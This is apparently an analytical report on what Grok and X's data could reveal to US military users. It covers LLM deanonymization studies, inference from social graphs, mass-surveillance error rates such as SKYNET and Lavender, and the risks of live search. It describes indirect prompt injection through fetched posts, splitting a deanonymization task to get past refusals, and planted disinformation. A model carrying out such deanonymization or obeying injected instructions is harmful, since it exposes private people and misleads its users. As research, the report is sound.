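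In the newest large test, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 realistic interviews about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit, removed the direct identifiers, and asked 15 model configurations who was speaking. The best five each named 47% to 48% of the speakers correctly, and two of those five were open-weight models, like Llama. For most of the stronger models, 89% to 97% of the answers marked as high confidence were correct, so an attacker could keep only those answers and make few errors.

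### Does training on the platform help?

There appears to be no published test of whether a current model trained on X posts infers more about X users than an equally capable model that was not, which is the important question for a company that owns both X and Grok. Wen and Li left Grok out of their study. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models' training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They could not isolate the effect of this difference because developers rarely disclose what they train on.

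The indirect evidence is mixed. Memorizing posts seems to matter little for inferring traits. Staab and colleagues gave models the openings of 720 longer Reddit comments and asked them to continue each one. The models reproduced almost nothing except well-known jokes, web addresses and other text common across the internet, yet some of them inferred traits very well from the same collection of comments.

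*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a person wrote a tweet after reading 20 of their earlier ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.845 on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on tweets posted after its training ended, but these came from a different, more prominent group of users, whose older tweets may have been in its training data.

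Training on text from the same platform helps, at least for small specialized models. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) compared models that judge whether two texts share an author. On Reddit posts, a model trained on Reddit scored 0.80, one trained on Amazon reviews 0.71 and one trained on fan fiction 0.67. A baseline that compares only grammatical features scored 0.63. *Layered Insights* (2025) reports a larger gap on a related task, picking the author from a list of candidates. Its model put the right Reddit author in its top eight guesses 64% of the time when the training data included Reddit and fan fiction, and 30% when the data was Amazon reviews and fan fiction.

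These experiments compare a model trained on a site's posts with one trained on none. Grok's rivals differ from the second model because they were trained on a large part of the public web, which is full of informal writing. *Layered Insights* also found that training on Reddit carried over well to the other two sources. A model that learned slang and local references from Reddit can probably interpret most posts on X.

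A platform owner's advantage more plausibly lies in the data attached to posts, such as where people wrote them and who responded. In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022) further trained several small models on posts that carried map coordinates. One version learned only to fill in missing words, while the other also learned to predict the coordinates. Both were trained on the same posts, but the version that used the coordinates was consistently better at tasks such as placing a new post on the map. Its lead was largest when neither version had been trained specifically for the task.

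Twitter researchers found something similar with records of who liked, replied to or reposted what. In *TwHIN-BERT*, Zhang, Malkov and colleagues (2022) gave models a user and 1,000 tweets, one of which the user had engaged with, and measured how often the models ranked that tweet in the top ten. Chance would give 1%. Across 50 languages, a general model trained on web text scored 8.5%, a model trained on the text of 7 billion tweets scored 11.6%, and a model of the same size that also learned from the engagement records scored 14.4%. The last two models were trained on the same tweets, so the difference between them can be attributed to the engagement records. But these models were very small by current standards, and predicting what someone will like is a different task from inferring their religion.

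X may share its engagement data with xAI, which has not said whether it trains Grok on that data. Training on X posts probably adds little to what a leading model can infer from the text of posts alone, but it may add more if xAI also trains on the data attached to the posts.

What a model learned in training could also matter on a classified network with no internet connection. Wen and Li ran three open-weight models without web search, and the models still named 15% to 28% of the people correctly. Without search, the best of them, Kimi K3, gave high-confidence answers for 12% of the interviews, compared with 39% with search, and more than 93% of its high-confidence answers were still right. The people in that test had websites and had held public question-and-answer sessions, so they were far better known than a typical X user. A model trained on X might know more about people who are prominent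 only there.

xAI could settle the question with a controlled experiment. It would start from one model and further train three copies of it. One would get X posts, one the same posts with their engagement and location data, and one an equal amount of informal text from other sites. The company would check that the three copies were equally good at general tasks. It would then need X users who agreed to take part and to state their real age, home town, job and politics, because labels guessed by researchers would reintroduce the weakness in Staab and colleagues' data. Before training, it would pick half of these users at random and remove their posts from all the training data.

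All three copies would then predict the users' traits from posts written after training ended. If the copies trained on X did better on users whose posts were left out of training, they would have learned something general about the platform. If they did better still on users whose posts were included, they would have retained information about individuals. With 2,000 users in each half and accuracy around 80%, chance would rarely move the difference between halves by more than about 2.5 percentage points, so the test could detect a gain large enough to matter in practice. Outsiders could run a weaker version on an open model with licensed posts. Comparing Grok with a rival would provide little evidence, because the two differ in too many other ways.

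### How well defenses hold

People can try to remove the clues before they post, but they are bad at spotting them. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from short texts. The participants did little better than chance, and their own rewrites usually failed to block the inference.

Automatic tools that mask names, places and dates do somewhat better. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial tool on their Reddit comments, and GPT-4's accuracy in inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best when people had stated a trait outright. On the comments that human labelers found hardest, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only about eight percentage points. In the Nottingham posts, such a tool would probably mask Goose Fair but leave the exam grades and the drug round.

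Wen and Li tested several defenses on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already named the speaker. The models' average accuracy was 75% on the original text, 62% after a tool masked the names of people, places and organizations, and 46% when a model also paraphrased the result. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut accuracy to 34%, the lowest for any change to the text. Even then, some of the models flagged the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors, and kept their original answer. False details also make the text inaccurate, so they don't help anyone who wants to be both anonymous and accurate.

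A defense that misleads the model can harm someone else. When the right person appeared in the models' search results but the models gave a different answer, 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person. If a security agency is using the model, that person may never find out why the agency became interested in them.

Refusals are a weak barrier. In the 2023 test, Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and many of those refusals seem to have been reactions to sensitive topics in the comments. Wen and Li found that an explicit privacy instruction cut average accuracy to 22%, but the effect varied widely. Two configurations stopped naming anyone, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate than it had been on the unprotected text. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search, so an operator who can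 see the search record would still have it.

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary of the study for general readers, Lermen points out that an attacker can break the job of identifying an account into steps that look innocent, such as summarizing a profile or ranking a list. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model that runs on a private machine. A government agency with a lawful reason to identify an account would expect the model to help, and xAI has accepted the "any lawful use" standard for its work on classified systems.

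Lermen thinks the most effective short-term measure is for platforms to restrict access to their data. They can limit how many posts a program may fetch, detect scrapers and block bulk exports. This makes it harder for a stalker or a criminal gang to collect posts for free. It does not stop the company that owns the archive, or a customer that pays for the full stream of posts.

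## Inferring traits and membership from social graphs

A person's contacts can reveal a good deal about them, even if they never post anything for a language model to read. Security agencies studied contact records, mostly phone records, long before they had language models. Their experience is the best available evidence on what happens when an agency searches a whole population for a few people.

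### Estimating a trait from contacts

Inference from a social graph relies on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Friends often share an age, home town, religion or political leaning, partly because people choose friends who resemble them and partly because schools, workplaces and churches bring similar people together.

The simplest method estimates the probability that a person has a trait as a weighted average over their contacts:

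p(i) = Σ w(i,j) × p(j) ÷ Σ w(i,j)

Both sums run over every contact j of person i. The weight w(i,j) measures how close the two people are, for example by the number of messages they exchange in a week. The value p(j) is 1 if the contact has the trait, 0 if they don't, and an estimate between 0 and 1 if this is unknown.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Ana, an invented person, supports a banned political party. She has four contacts:

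| Ana's contact | Messages a week with Ana | Supports the party |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 | Yes |
| Cara | 3 | Yes |
| Dev | 1 | No |
| Ella | 1 | Unknown |

Ella's only other contact is Dev, and they exchange three messages a week. The analyst starts by guessing 0.5 for Ella, which gives Ana an estimate of (5 + 3 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.85. Ella's own estimate is then (1 × 0.85 + 3 × 0) ÷ 4, or 0.21. Using that figure in Ana's sum lowers her estimate to 0.82, and repeating the process barely changes either estimate. The analyst now has estimates for two people who disclosed nothing, including Ella, who has no contact recorded as supporting the party.

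The 0.82 does not mean that Ana has an 82% chance of supporting the party, because the formula treats all traits alike, while friends share some traits much more reliably than others. To correct for this, researchers usually take people who have stated whether they have the trait and measure how often it occurs among those with a given share of friends who have it. They then apply that relationship to everyone else.

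### What contacts reveal

One of the best-known early tests was a class project by two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree. They downloaded 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university's network and found that the percentage of a man's friends who identified as gay strongly predicted his own orientation, according to the abstract quoted by FlowingData, a statistics blog. The analysis covered 1,544 men who described themselves as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual, according to DaniWeb, a technology forum. The students then ran their program on ten men they knew to be gay who had not stated an orientation on Facebook, and it predicted that all ten were gay.

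Ten out of ten is limited evidence, because a program that found only 74% of gay men would still get that result about one time in twenty. Men whose classmates knew they were gay may also have had more openly gay friends than men who had told nobody. A test on gay men alone can't show how many straight men the program would flag. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 1,544 straight men, that would be 31 men, almost as many as the 33 gay men in the sample.

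Location is easier to infer, because people mostly see friends who live nearby. *Find Me If You Can* (2010), by Backstrom, Sun and Marlow, all then at Facebook, used the home addresses that some Facebook users had entered to measure how the chance of friendship falls with distance, which is roughly in inverse proportion. To locate a user, the algorithm calculated how probable the user's actual friendships would be if they lived at each friend's address, and chose the address that made them most probable. Among users with at least 16 friends whose addresses were on file, it placed 69.1% within 25 miles of home, compared with 57.2% when using the user's IP address.

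A graph can also link people to things they have endorsed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, an average of about 170 each. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers and predicted traits from those. The predictions had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.95 for distinguishing Black users from white users, 0.88 for gay and straight men, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians and Muslims.

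The 0.88 means that if the researchers picked one gay and one straight man at random, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. This is much easier than finding the gay men in a crowd of mostly straight ones, but press reports often claimed that the method identified gay men with 88% accuracy. More worryingly, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model mostly relied on Likes that seemed to have nothing to do with orientation.

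Income was harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates from 2,623 Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.43 with actual income, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in income between people.

People who never joined a platform are exposed too, because members upload their address books. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, tested this on Friendster, a defunct social network whose data survived. He treated people who joined later as non-members at each earlier date. Members' profiles and contact lists predicted the non-members' sexual orientation and relationship status better than chance, and the predictions improved as the site grew and more members shared their contacts. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in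 *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, had already shown that a platform can often work out whether two non-members know each other if one member has both their email addresses.

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 95% of what is predictable about a person can be predicted from their contacts alone. It comes from *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017), which used 30.9 million posts from 13,905 Twitter users, grouped around 927 people and the 15 accounts each mentioned most often. The study estimated the highest rate at which any method could guess a person's next word from earlier text, and did not build a predictor.

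The ceiling averaged about 53% with only a person's own earlier posts, and posts from eight or nine contacts alone were enough to reach the same level. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of contacts gave 60.8% from the contacts alone and 64.0% from the contacts and the person together. The 95% is the first of these figures divided by the second.

The 95% figure overstates what friends reveal. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with strangers, or with random posts written at about the same times, the ceiling on next-word prediction still reached 51.2%. Much of that predictability comes from ordinary English and the day's news. Above that baseline, real contacts supplied 9.6 of a possible 12.8 percentage points, or about 75%. That is still a lot, but it measures how predictable someone's words are, so the 95% is not the chance of guessing a person's religion.

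These studies are also old, and each used a platform as it was at the time, but the basic result has held up across different traits and sites. An X user can therefore opt out of AI training, protect their account or delete it without changing what their friends' accounts reveal about them.

### Matching one graph to another

Contacts can identify an account as well as describe its owner. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, took a graph of Twitter accounts with the names removed and matched it to a graph of accounts on the photo site Flickr. They used nothing but the pattern of connections:

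1. Seeds. The attacker first finds a small number of people in both graphs by some other means. The experiment used 150.
2. Comparison. For each unmatched Twitter account, the program looks at those of its contacts that it has already matched, and counts how many of them are also contacts of a given Flickr account. It discounts popular accounts, which have contacts in common with almost everyone.
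3. Decision. If one Flickr account scores clearly higher than the runner-up, the program accepts the match.
4. Repetition. Each new match is evidence for the next, so the matching spreads outward from the seeds.

*An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) describes a program that matched accounts between a Twitter graph of 224,000 accounts and a Flickr graph of 3.3 million. Among people who verifiably had accounts on both, it matched 30.8% correctly and 12.1% to the wrong account, and left the rest unmatched. The 12.1% is a share of everyone tested, though it is often quoted as the error rate. Of the matches the program made, 28% were wrong, so its precision was about 72%.

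An agency that holds a country's call records could in principle match them to a follow graph in the same way. The matching would probably be less successful than in the Flickr experiment, because the people someone phones, such as relatives, often differ from the accounts they follow, such as celebrities.

### Where X keeps its graph

Language models do not normally have the follow graph, because developers train them mainly on text. X's recommender, the system that picks which posts each user sees, uses the graph constantly.

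X says in its description of the For You feed, updated on May 15, 2026, that when a user opens the app, the system fetches the accounts they follow, their history of likes, replies and shares, their IP address, and "mutual follow graphs", which record who follows whom back. It gathers candidate posts from followed accounts and the rest of the platform. A ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The feed shows the posts with the highest weighted total of these probabilities.

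X's engineers adapted the network design of Grok-1, a model that xAI released openly in 2024, to predict clicks. X calls the resulting ranking model "Grok-based", but it is separate from the Grok chatbot, so a soldier who asks the chatbot a question is not querying the ranking model.

X's older recommender, whose code is also public, had parts that an intelligence analyst would recognize. X's guide to the code lists a component that sorts users into communities, another that predicts how likely one user is to interact with another, and a service that can count how many of the accounts one user follows have liked a second user's posts. X built them to choose posts, but they can also be used to infer who belongs with whom. X says its newer system has dropped every hand-designed feature and learns from engagement history instead. X still uses follows, however, and in July 2026 it began boosting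 replies from people a user follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

In August X released 10 to 15 times as much code as before, including the weights it gives to different signals. Its head of product told TechCrunch that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The code shows what X can compute, but it does not include users' connections, which remain in X's databases. Outsiders also cannot check that X runs the code it published.

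The tools that X and xAI give to AI models vary widely in how much of the social graph they expose, and Grok's standard search tool exposes the least. xAI's *X Search*, updated in October 2026, describes four functions: searching posts by keyword, searching them by meaning, finding users by name or description, and fetching a post with its replies. None of them lists an account's followers, though a thread shows who replied to whom.

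A separate X service connects Grok, Claude and other AI tools to the platform. According to X, a model using it can see who liked, reposted or quoted a post, and can read the posts that mention a given user. With enough queries, the model could map who interacts with whom.

Outside software can query X's full follow graph through the platform's programming interface. X's *Follows* documents how an approved developer can retrieve any user's follower and following lists. In 2024 X restricted these lookups to Enterprise customers and described their use as "network analysis". According to its developer pages, X also offers an open-source connector that gives an AI agent access to more than 200 of the interface's functions. An analyst with a working connection could therefore feed the graph piece by piece to Grok or to a competitor's model.

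A general-purpose model may not interpret such data well. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) asked several models to decide who would befriend whom among a set of invented people. The resulting networks had a realistic overall shape, but the models relied on politics more than on any other trait and made friendships more partisan than in real life. Such a model might conclude too readily that someone shares their friends' politics. A method fitted to real connections, like those in the Facebook studies, would not have this problem.

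A copy of the tables in X's recommender would give an agency much of X's social graph, because the tables hold a learned list of numbers for each user, and similar users have similar lists. Installing Grok on a classified network does not transfer the graph. There is no public evidence that X has given such tables to any government, but anyone trying to keep platform data away from an agency should still be at least as concerned about the recommender as about the chatbot.

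### Three hops from one phone number

Contact chaining means starting from one person, called the seed, and collecting their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, and so on. Each step is called a hop. The US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with Americans' phone records, which it collected in bulk after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, gave an example in its 2014 *Report on the Telephone Records Program*. If every phone number has 75 contacts that have not yet appeared in the chain, the first hop from a suspicious number reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third 421,875. A single query would therefore return calling records involving more than 420,000 numbers.

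Real chains grow more slowly because friends have friends in common, but hubs make them grow faster. If a suspect calls a taxi company, the second hop includes all of its customers, so an analyst has to remove such numbers to get anything useful. Follow graphs have far larger hubs than phone records, since an account that follows a football club is two hops away from millions of fans.

Collecting data on enough people and their direct contacts can cover a large part of a population. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a quiz app collected data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* calculated that 270,000 installations would have exposed 68.0 million American profiles, about 32% of the network. Facebook's later estimate was 70.6 million.

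The board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which phone records from the NSA program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and limited later queries to two hops. The board's finding is a reason to doubt that a bigger graph produces more discoveries, though it does not show that contact chaining is useless, because the agency could also chain from records it obtained by other means.

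### 99,000 wrong names

The main difficulty in finding members of a small group is their low base rate, or share of the whole population. If they are very rare, even a small error rate among everyone else will produce far more false matches than correct ones.

The best-documented example is SKYNET, an NSA program that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The program used the phone records of 55 million people and scored each person on dozens of features, including trips between particular cities, the people they called on arrival, and how often they changed SIM cards. At a threshold that found 50% of the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people.

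The slides do not include the number of couriers. If 2,000 of the 55 million people were targets, or one in 27,500, the program would have found 1,000 of them. It would also have flagged 0.18% of the others, or about 99,000 people who had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. Its precision would be 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1%.

By another measure, the same program was 99.8% accurate, since it classified nearly all of the 55 million correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would have been more than 99.99% accurate, so a vendor's accuracy figure means very little without precision and the base rate.

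After the NSA added more training data, the slides reported a much lower false-positive rate of 0.008%. These are the results for both rates and for the rate that would be needed to get one right name for every wrong one, again with 2,000 targets and 50% recall:

| False-positive rate | Wrong names | Right names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1,000 | 19% |
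| 0.0018% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Even these figures are uncertain. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, wrote that the agency had only seven known couriers to train and test the program on. If recall measured on seven people is 50%, the true recall could easily be 20% or 80%.

The highest-scoring person in the slides was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and he denied belonging to any militant group. A journalist who covers militants travels to the same places as a courier and calls some of the same people, so more data of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake.

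The title of Grothoff and Porup's article goes further than the evidence. Robbins (2016) objected in the Guardian article *Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?* that nobody had shown a link between the program's scores and drone strikes. The slides are good evidence that the NSA built such a classifier and that its list would have been mostly wrong, but they don't show how the agency used the list.

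### Lavender

There is more evidence about the use of Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported on it for +972 Magazine and Local Call in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

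Such a system can draw some of its features from the social graph. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, which Abraham quoted, gave examples for a machine of this type, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. The officers said that the army approved the list for general use after checking a random sample of several hundred marked people and finding that 90% were linked to Hamas. They also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name before a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

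If the 90% is right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so this was roughly 0.16% of those who were not militants. SKYNET's false-positive rate was almost the same, at 0.18%, yet only about 1% of its list would have been right. The difference comes from the base rate, which on these figures was at least one militant per 70 people in Gaza, compared with one per 27,500 in the Pakistani example. A system that performs acceptably in Gaza could therefore be close to useless in a country at peace.

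The 90% figure also depends on what counted as a link to Hamas. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included civil defense workers. A system trained on such examples will mark more people like them, and a reviewer who uses the same loose definition will count those results as correct.

The Israeli military rejected the account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the conditions in international law and the army's own directives.

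Nobody outside the military can inspect the system, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Both sides accept that a database of suspected militants existed and that staff consulted it when choosing targets. They disagree about whether software decided who was in it and how much checking followed. The accounts of six officers are substantial evidence of how much checking was done, even though the officers were anonymous, because they described their own work with the system. The military's statement describes its rules, but staff can break rules in wartime.

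### When such a list is useful

A list can still give investigators useful leads when 99% of the people on it are not targets. In the SKYNET example, picking a person at random from the list instead of from the whole population raised the chance of finding a target from one in 27,500 to one in 100, which made the search 275 times more efficient.

Precision depends heavily on the next check. If a second test passes 90% of real targets and only 1% of other people, applying it to the 100,000 names leaves 900 targets and 990 others, raising precision from 1% to 48%. A third test of the same quality would leave 810 targets and about 10 others, raising precision to 99%.

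This works only if each test uses different evidence. A reviewer who looks at the same phone records again will be misled by the same travel pattern. A minute's search for Zaidan's name, however, would have shown that he was a well-known journalist, which explained his score. This is a fair argument for giving analysts a language model that can read what a flagged person has published. It could clear many innocent people with little effort, provided that analysts withhold the score until the model has made its assessment, so that the score doesn't bias it. It would help less with people who post nothing, which would include many of those on a list drawn from phone records.

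A wrong lead does little harm if it is dropped after someone reads a public profile, but a great deal if it leads to a wiretap, a visa refusal or an airstrike. Spending an hour on a first check of each of the 100,000 names would take about 55 analysts a full year. At 20 seconds a name, one analyst could finish in 14 weeks but would learn almost nothing beyond the score.

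## Live access to the platform, and the hostile content that comes with it

Live search can give a model current posts by a named person, which its weights cannot supply. But it can also show the platform's owner what an agency is looking for, and it lets anyone with an account get text to the model within minutes.

### From question to answer

Suppose that late one evening an analyst asks Grok what people are posting about explosions near the Romanian port of Constanța. Grok would go through four steps:

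1. Query. Grok turns the question into one or more searches. One might look for the port's name next to the Romanian word for "explosion", newest posts first. Another might search by meaning, which could also find someone who wrote only that their windows had rattled.
2. Retrieval. The search tool fetches matching posts from X. It runs on xAI's servers, not on the analyst's machine, as the company explains under its newest name in SpaceXSI's *Tools Overview*.
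3. Reading. The tool adds the posts to the text that Grok works from, next to the analyst's question. Grok can then open a whole thread or search again.
4. Answer. Grok writes a summary with links to the posts, so the analyst can check them.

The model's weights let it read Romanian and summarize, but it takes the facts from the posts. An analyst would only have to enter an account name and a range of dates to read the boiler post by the woman with 90 followers.

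The filter accepts up to 20 accounts at once, and a developer can also let Grok examine the pictures and videos in the posts. xAI charges $5 for every 1,000 posts fetched, so 200 posts from each of 20 people would cost $20, plus the price of running the model. In Staab and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 inferred traits from far less text, an average of about 11 comments per person. These people could keep their posts out of the results by protecting their accounts, but not by opting out of AI training.

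### What public posts can warn of

Public posts can give very early warning of some events. *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) describes a detector that caught 96% of the earthquakes that Japan's weather agency rated at intensity 3 or above and sent alerts faster than the agency's own broadcasts. A similar detector at the US Geological Survey found 48 earthquakes worldwide in five months, with only two false alarms, and made most of its detections within two minutes. It missed more than 99% of the 5,175 earthquakes in the survey's catalog for those months, mostly because they were too small or too remote for many people to feel and post about.

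Military events also show up in posts. In May 2011 Sohaib Athar, an IT consultant in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, posted that a helicopter was hovering overhead at one in the morning. Hours later President Obama announced the raid that had killed Osama bin Laden. In 2015 an American general, Hawk Carlisle, said that airmen had spotted a post by an Islamic State member that revealed a headquarters building, and that US aircraft bombed it about 22 hours later.

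People who counter enemy propaganda also need to see it while it is spreading. A language model could help by reading thousands of posts in languages nobody on the shift speaks, which the keyword filters in the earthquake studies could not do.

This is a good reason to read public posts quickly, but a weaker reason to buy the model from X's owner. Companies such as Dataminr already sell alerts drawn from public posts, and Claude can search the full archive through X's connector. An adversary can read public posts too, and anyone guarding the bin Laden compound could have read Athar's posts.

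### Whether the military versions have it

On December 22, 2025, the Department of Defense, writing as the War Department, promised that Grok would give GenAI.mil users "real‑time global insights from the X platform" and called this a "decisive information advantage". xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), published the same day, described the access as "unique" and promised real-time insights "directly to the warfighter". It did not explain what military users would get that other customers could not.

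The promise was absent from the Department of War's notice for the August 2026 launch, which listed reasoning modes called Auto, Fast and Expert but did not mention X or any kind of search. SpaceX and xAI did not respond when Vincent asked for comment on the launch.

Security rules alone don't explain the omission. GenAI.mil's first model, Gemini, checks its answers against Google Search, and the War Department advertised this feature while stating that every tool on the portal was certified at IL5. ChatGPT's military version has what a person familiar with OpenAI's work called an "Offline Search capability", which gives citations and can be refreshed. The name suggests that it searches a stored copy of material instead of using a live connection. The department has announced neither live search nor offline search for Grok.

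SpaceXSI's page for government buyers still offers search across "the web, X, and news sources in real time" and models for "classified and unclassified environments", but does not specify which environments include the search. Grok most likely reached GenAI.mil without access to X, since the department mentioned playbooks and would probably also have mentioned a decisive advantage such as live access to X. This is only an inference from the department's silence. Any GenAI.mil user could check by asking Grok for a link to a post from the past hour.

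Even with a working connection, the portal's rules would limit what staff could look up. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a guide for defense staff from a few weeks before Grok arrived, lists personally identifiable information among the data they must not enter. Applied strictly, that rule would bar them from asking about a named private person.

Secret and Top Secret networks have no ordinary link to the internet, so Grok cannot query X from inside them. An agency can still import posts through one-way transfer equipment, and Grok could then search the copies. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether it does this with X.

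### What the questions give away

Microsoft has documented in unusual detail how live search can leak information. When a question needs current information, Microsoft's Copilot assistant writes a short query and sends it to Bing, the company's search engine. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who asks for financial information about Fabrikam, a fictional company that their employer might buy. Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Neither query mentions an acquisition, but a rival who knew which company had sent them could easily guess that it was considering one.

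Microsoft reduces the risk by removing the user's and employer's identities before it sends the query. It also promises not to use these queries for advertising or to train its foundation models. In its cloud for US government customers, search is off unless an administrator turns it on.

xAI's published terms for business customers are less specific about searches. In SpaceXSI's *Security*, the company explains that it stores prompts and answers for 30 days by default and does not train on them without permission. A customer can choose "zero data retention", under which xAI never writes them to disk, though the company advises most customers against it. The policy doesn't address what X's systems record about the searches themselves. xAI also offers an endpoint that keeps processing in the United States, but its guarantee excludes server-side tools, the category that includes X search. A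 defense contract presumably sets stricter terms.

Search queries can be sensitive together even though a single one rarely is. If government users searched 60 times in a month for posts by one ship's captain in Constanța, anyone who saw those searches would know that the US government was watching the captain and roughly when it had started. Olness warns defense staff about the same effect, "classification by aggregation", in which unclassified records become sensitive when combined.

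Foreign governments have recruited X employees before. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had sought information about its critics' accounts. A record of American intelligence queries would be a more valuable target than those accounts.

Terms also don't guarantee what the software sends. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads stopped shortly afterward without users installing an update, which suggests that the company changed something on its own servers. The company then deleted the data. Grok Build is a different product from Grok for Government, but the episode is a reason for the Pentagon to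 do its own traffic monitoring.

An agency can hide its searches from X's owner by copying the posts first and searching the copy on its own machines. The owner then learns only that the agency takes a feed. But the agency then holds posts by millions of people who don't interest it, whereas a live query might have fetched a few dozen posts. Copying X's roughly 350 million daily posts at the search tool's list price would cost $1.75 million a day, so the agency would need a bulk license.

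### False posts in live results

The posts about Constanța might be false. Someone who wanted the Americans to believe the port was burning could post an old video of a different fire, and other accounts could repeat it. Grok's search tool sorts posts by popularity or date, not by whether they are true. The analyst can limit the search to trusted accounts, but xAI's tool does not apply that limit when Grok opens a thread, so replies by strangers can still reach the model.

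Grok has repeated falsehoods from live material. TechCrunch reported that after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the bystander who had disarmed a gunman, as Edward Crabtree. The false name had spread through viral posts and a dubious news site. An analyst who asked Grok about the attack that day could have received the false name in a confident answer with a citation.

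Posts can change how a model behaves as well as what it presents as true. xAI blamed the antisemitic comments that Grok made in July 2025 on an update that was active for 16 hours and made the chatbot susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. This required no deliberate attack, because Grok had instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were vile.

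Attackers can also hide instructions in content that a model will read. A model receives the user's question and the fetched posts as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, against Bing's chatbot. The harm depends on what else the model can do. A chatbot that can only write an answer may mislead one analyst, while an agent that can also open internal documents and send queries to outside systems might disclose what is in those documents.

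### Claims planted by the Pravda network

The best-studied attempt by a state's supporters to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots, including Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted each chatbot three times about each claim, with an innocent question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of the 450 answers.

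Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* Of the answers from four chatbots, again including Grok, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to cast doubt on them. They concluded that the references came mainly from questions on which reliable sources had published little. NewsGuard's choice of claims and its hostile prompts probably explain much of the difference. Its 33% measures how chatbots handle a determined user, so the 5% is the better guide to ordinary questions.

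Military analysts often ask unusual questions, though. An analyst checking a claim about a skirmish in a border village may find no reliable coverage for days, which is when planted claims do best.

Live search seems to have made the problem worse. In August 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Grok's rate was 33%. Over the same year the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed the change largely to chatbots searching the web instead of replying that they had no current information, as earlier versions would have. Later that year the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group, found that four chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 18% of their answers about the war in Ukraine. Grok often linked to social media accounts that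 amplified Kremlin narratives. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

### Poisoned training data

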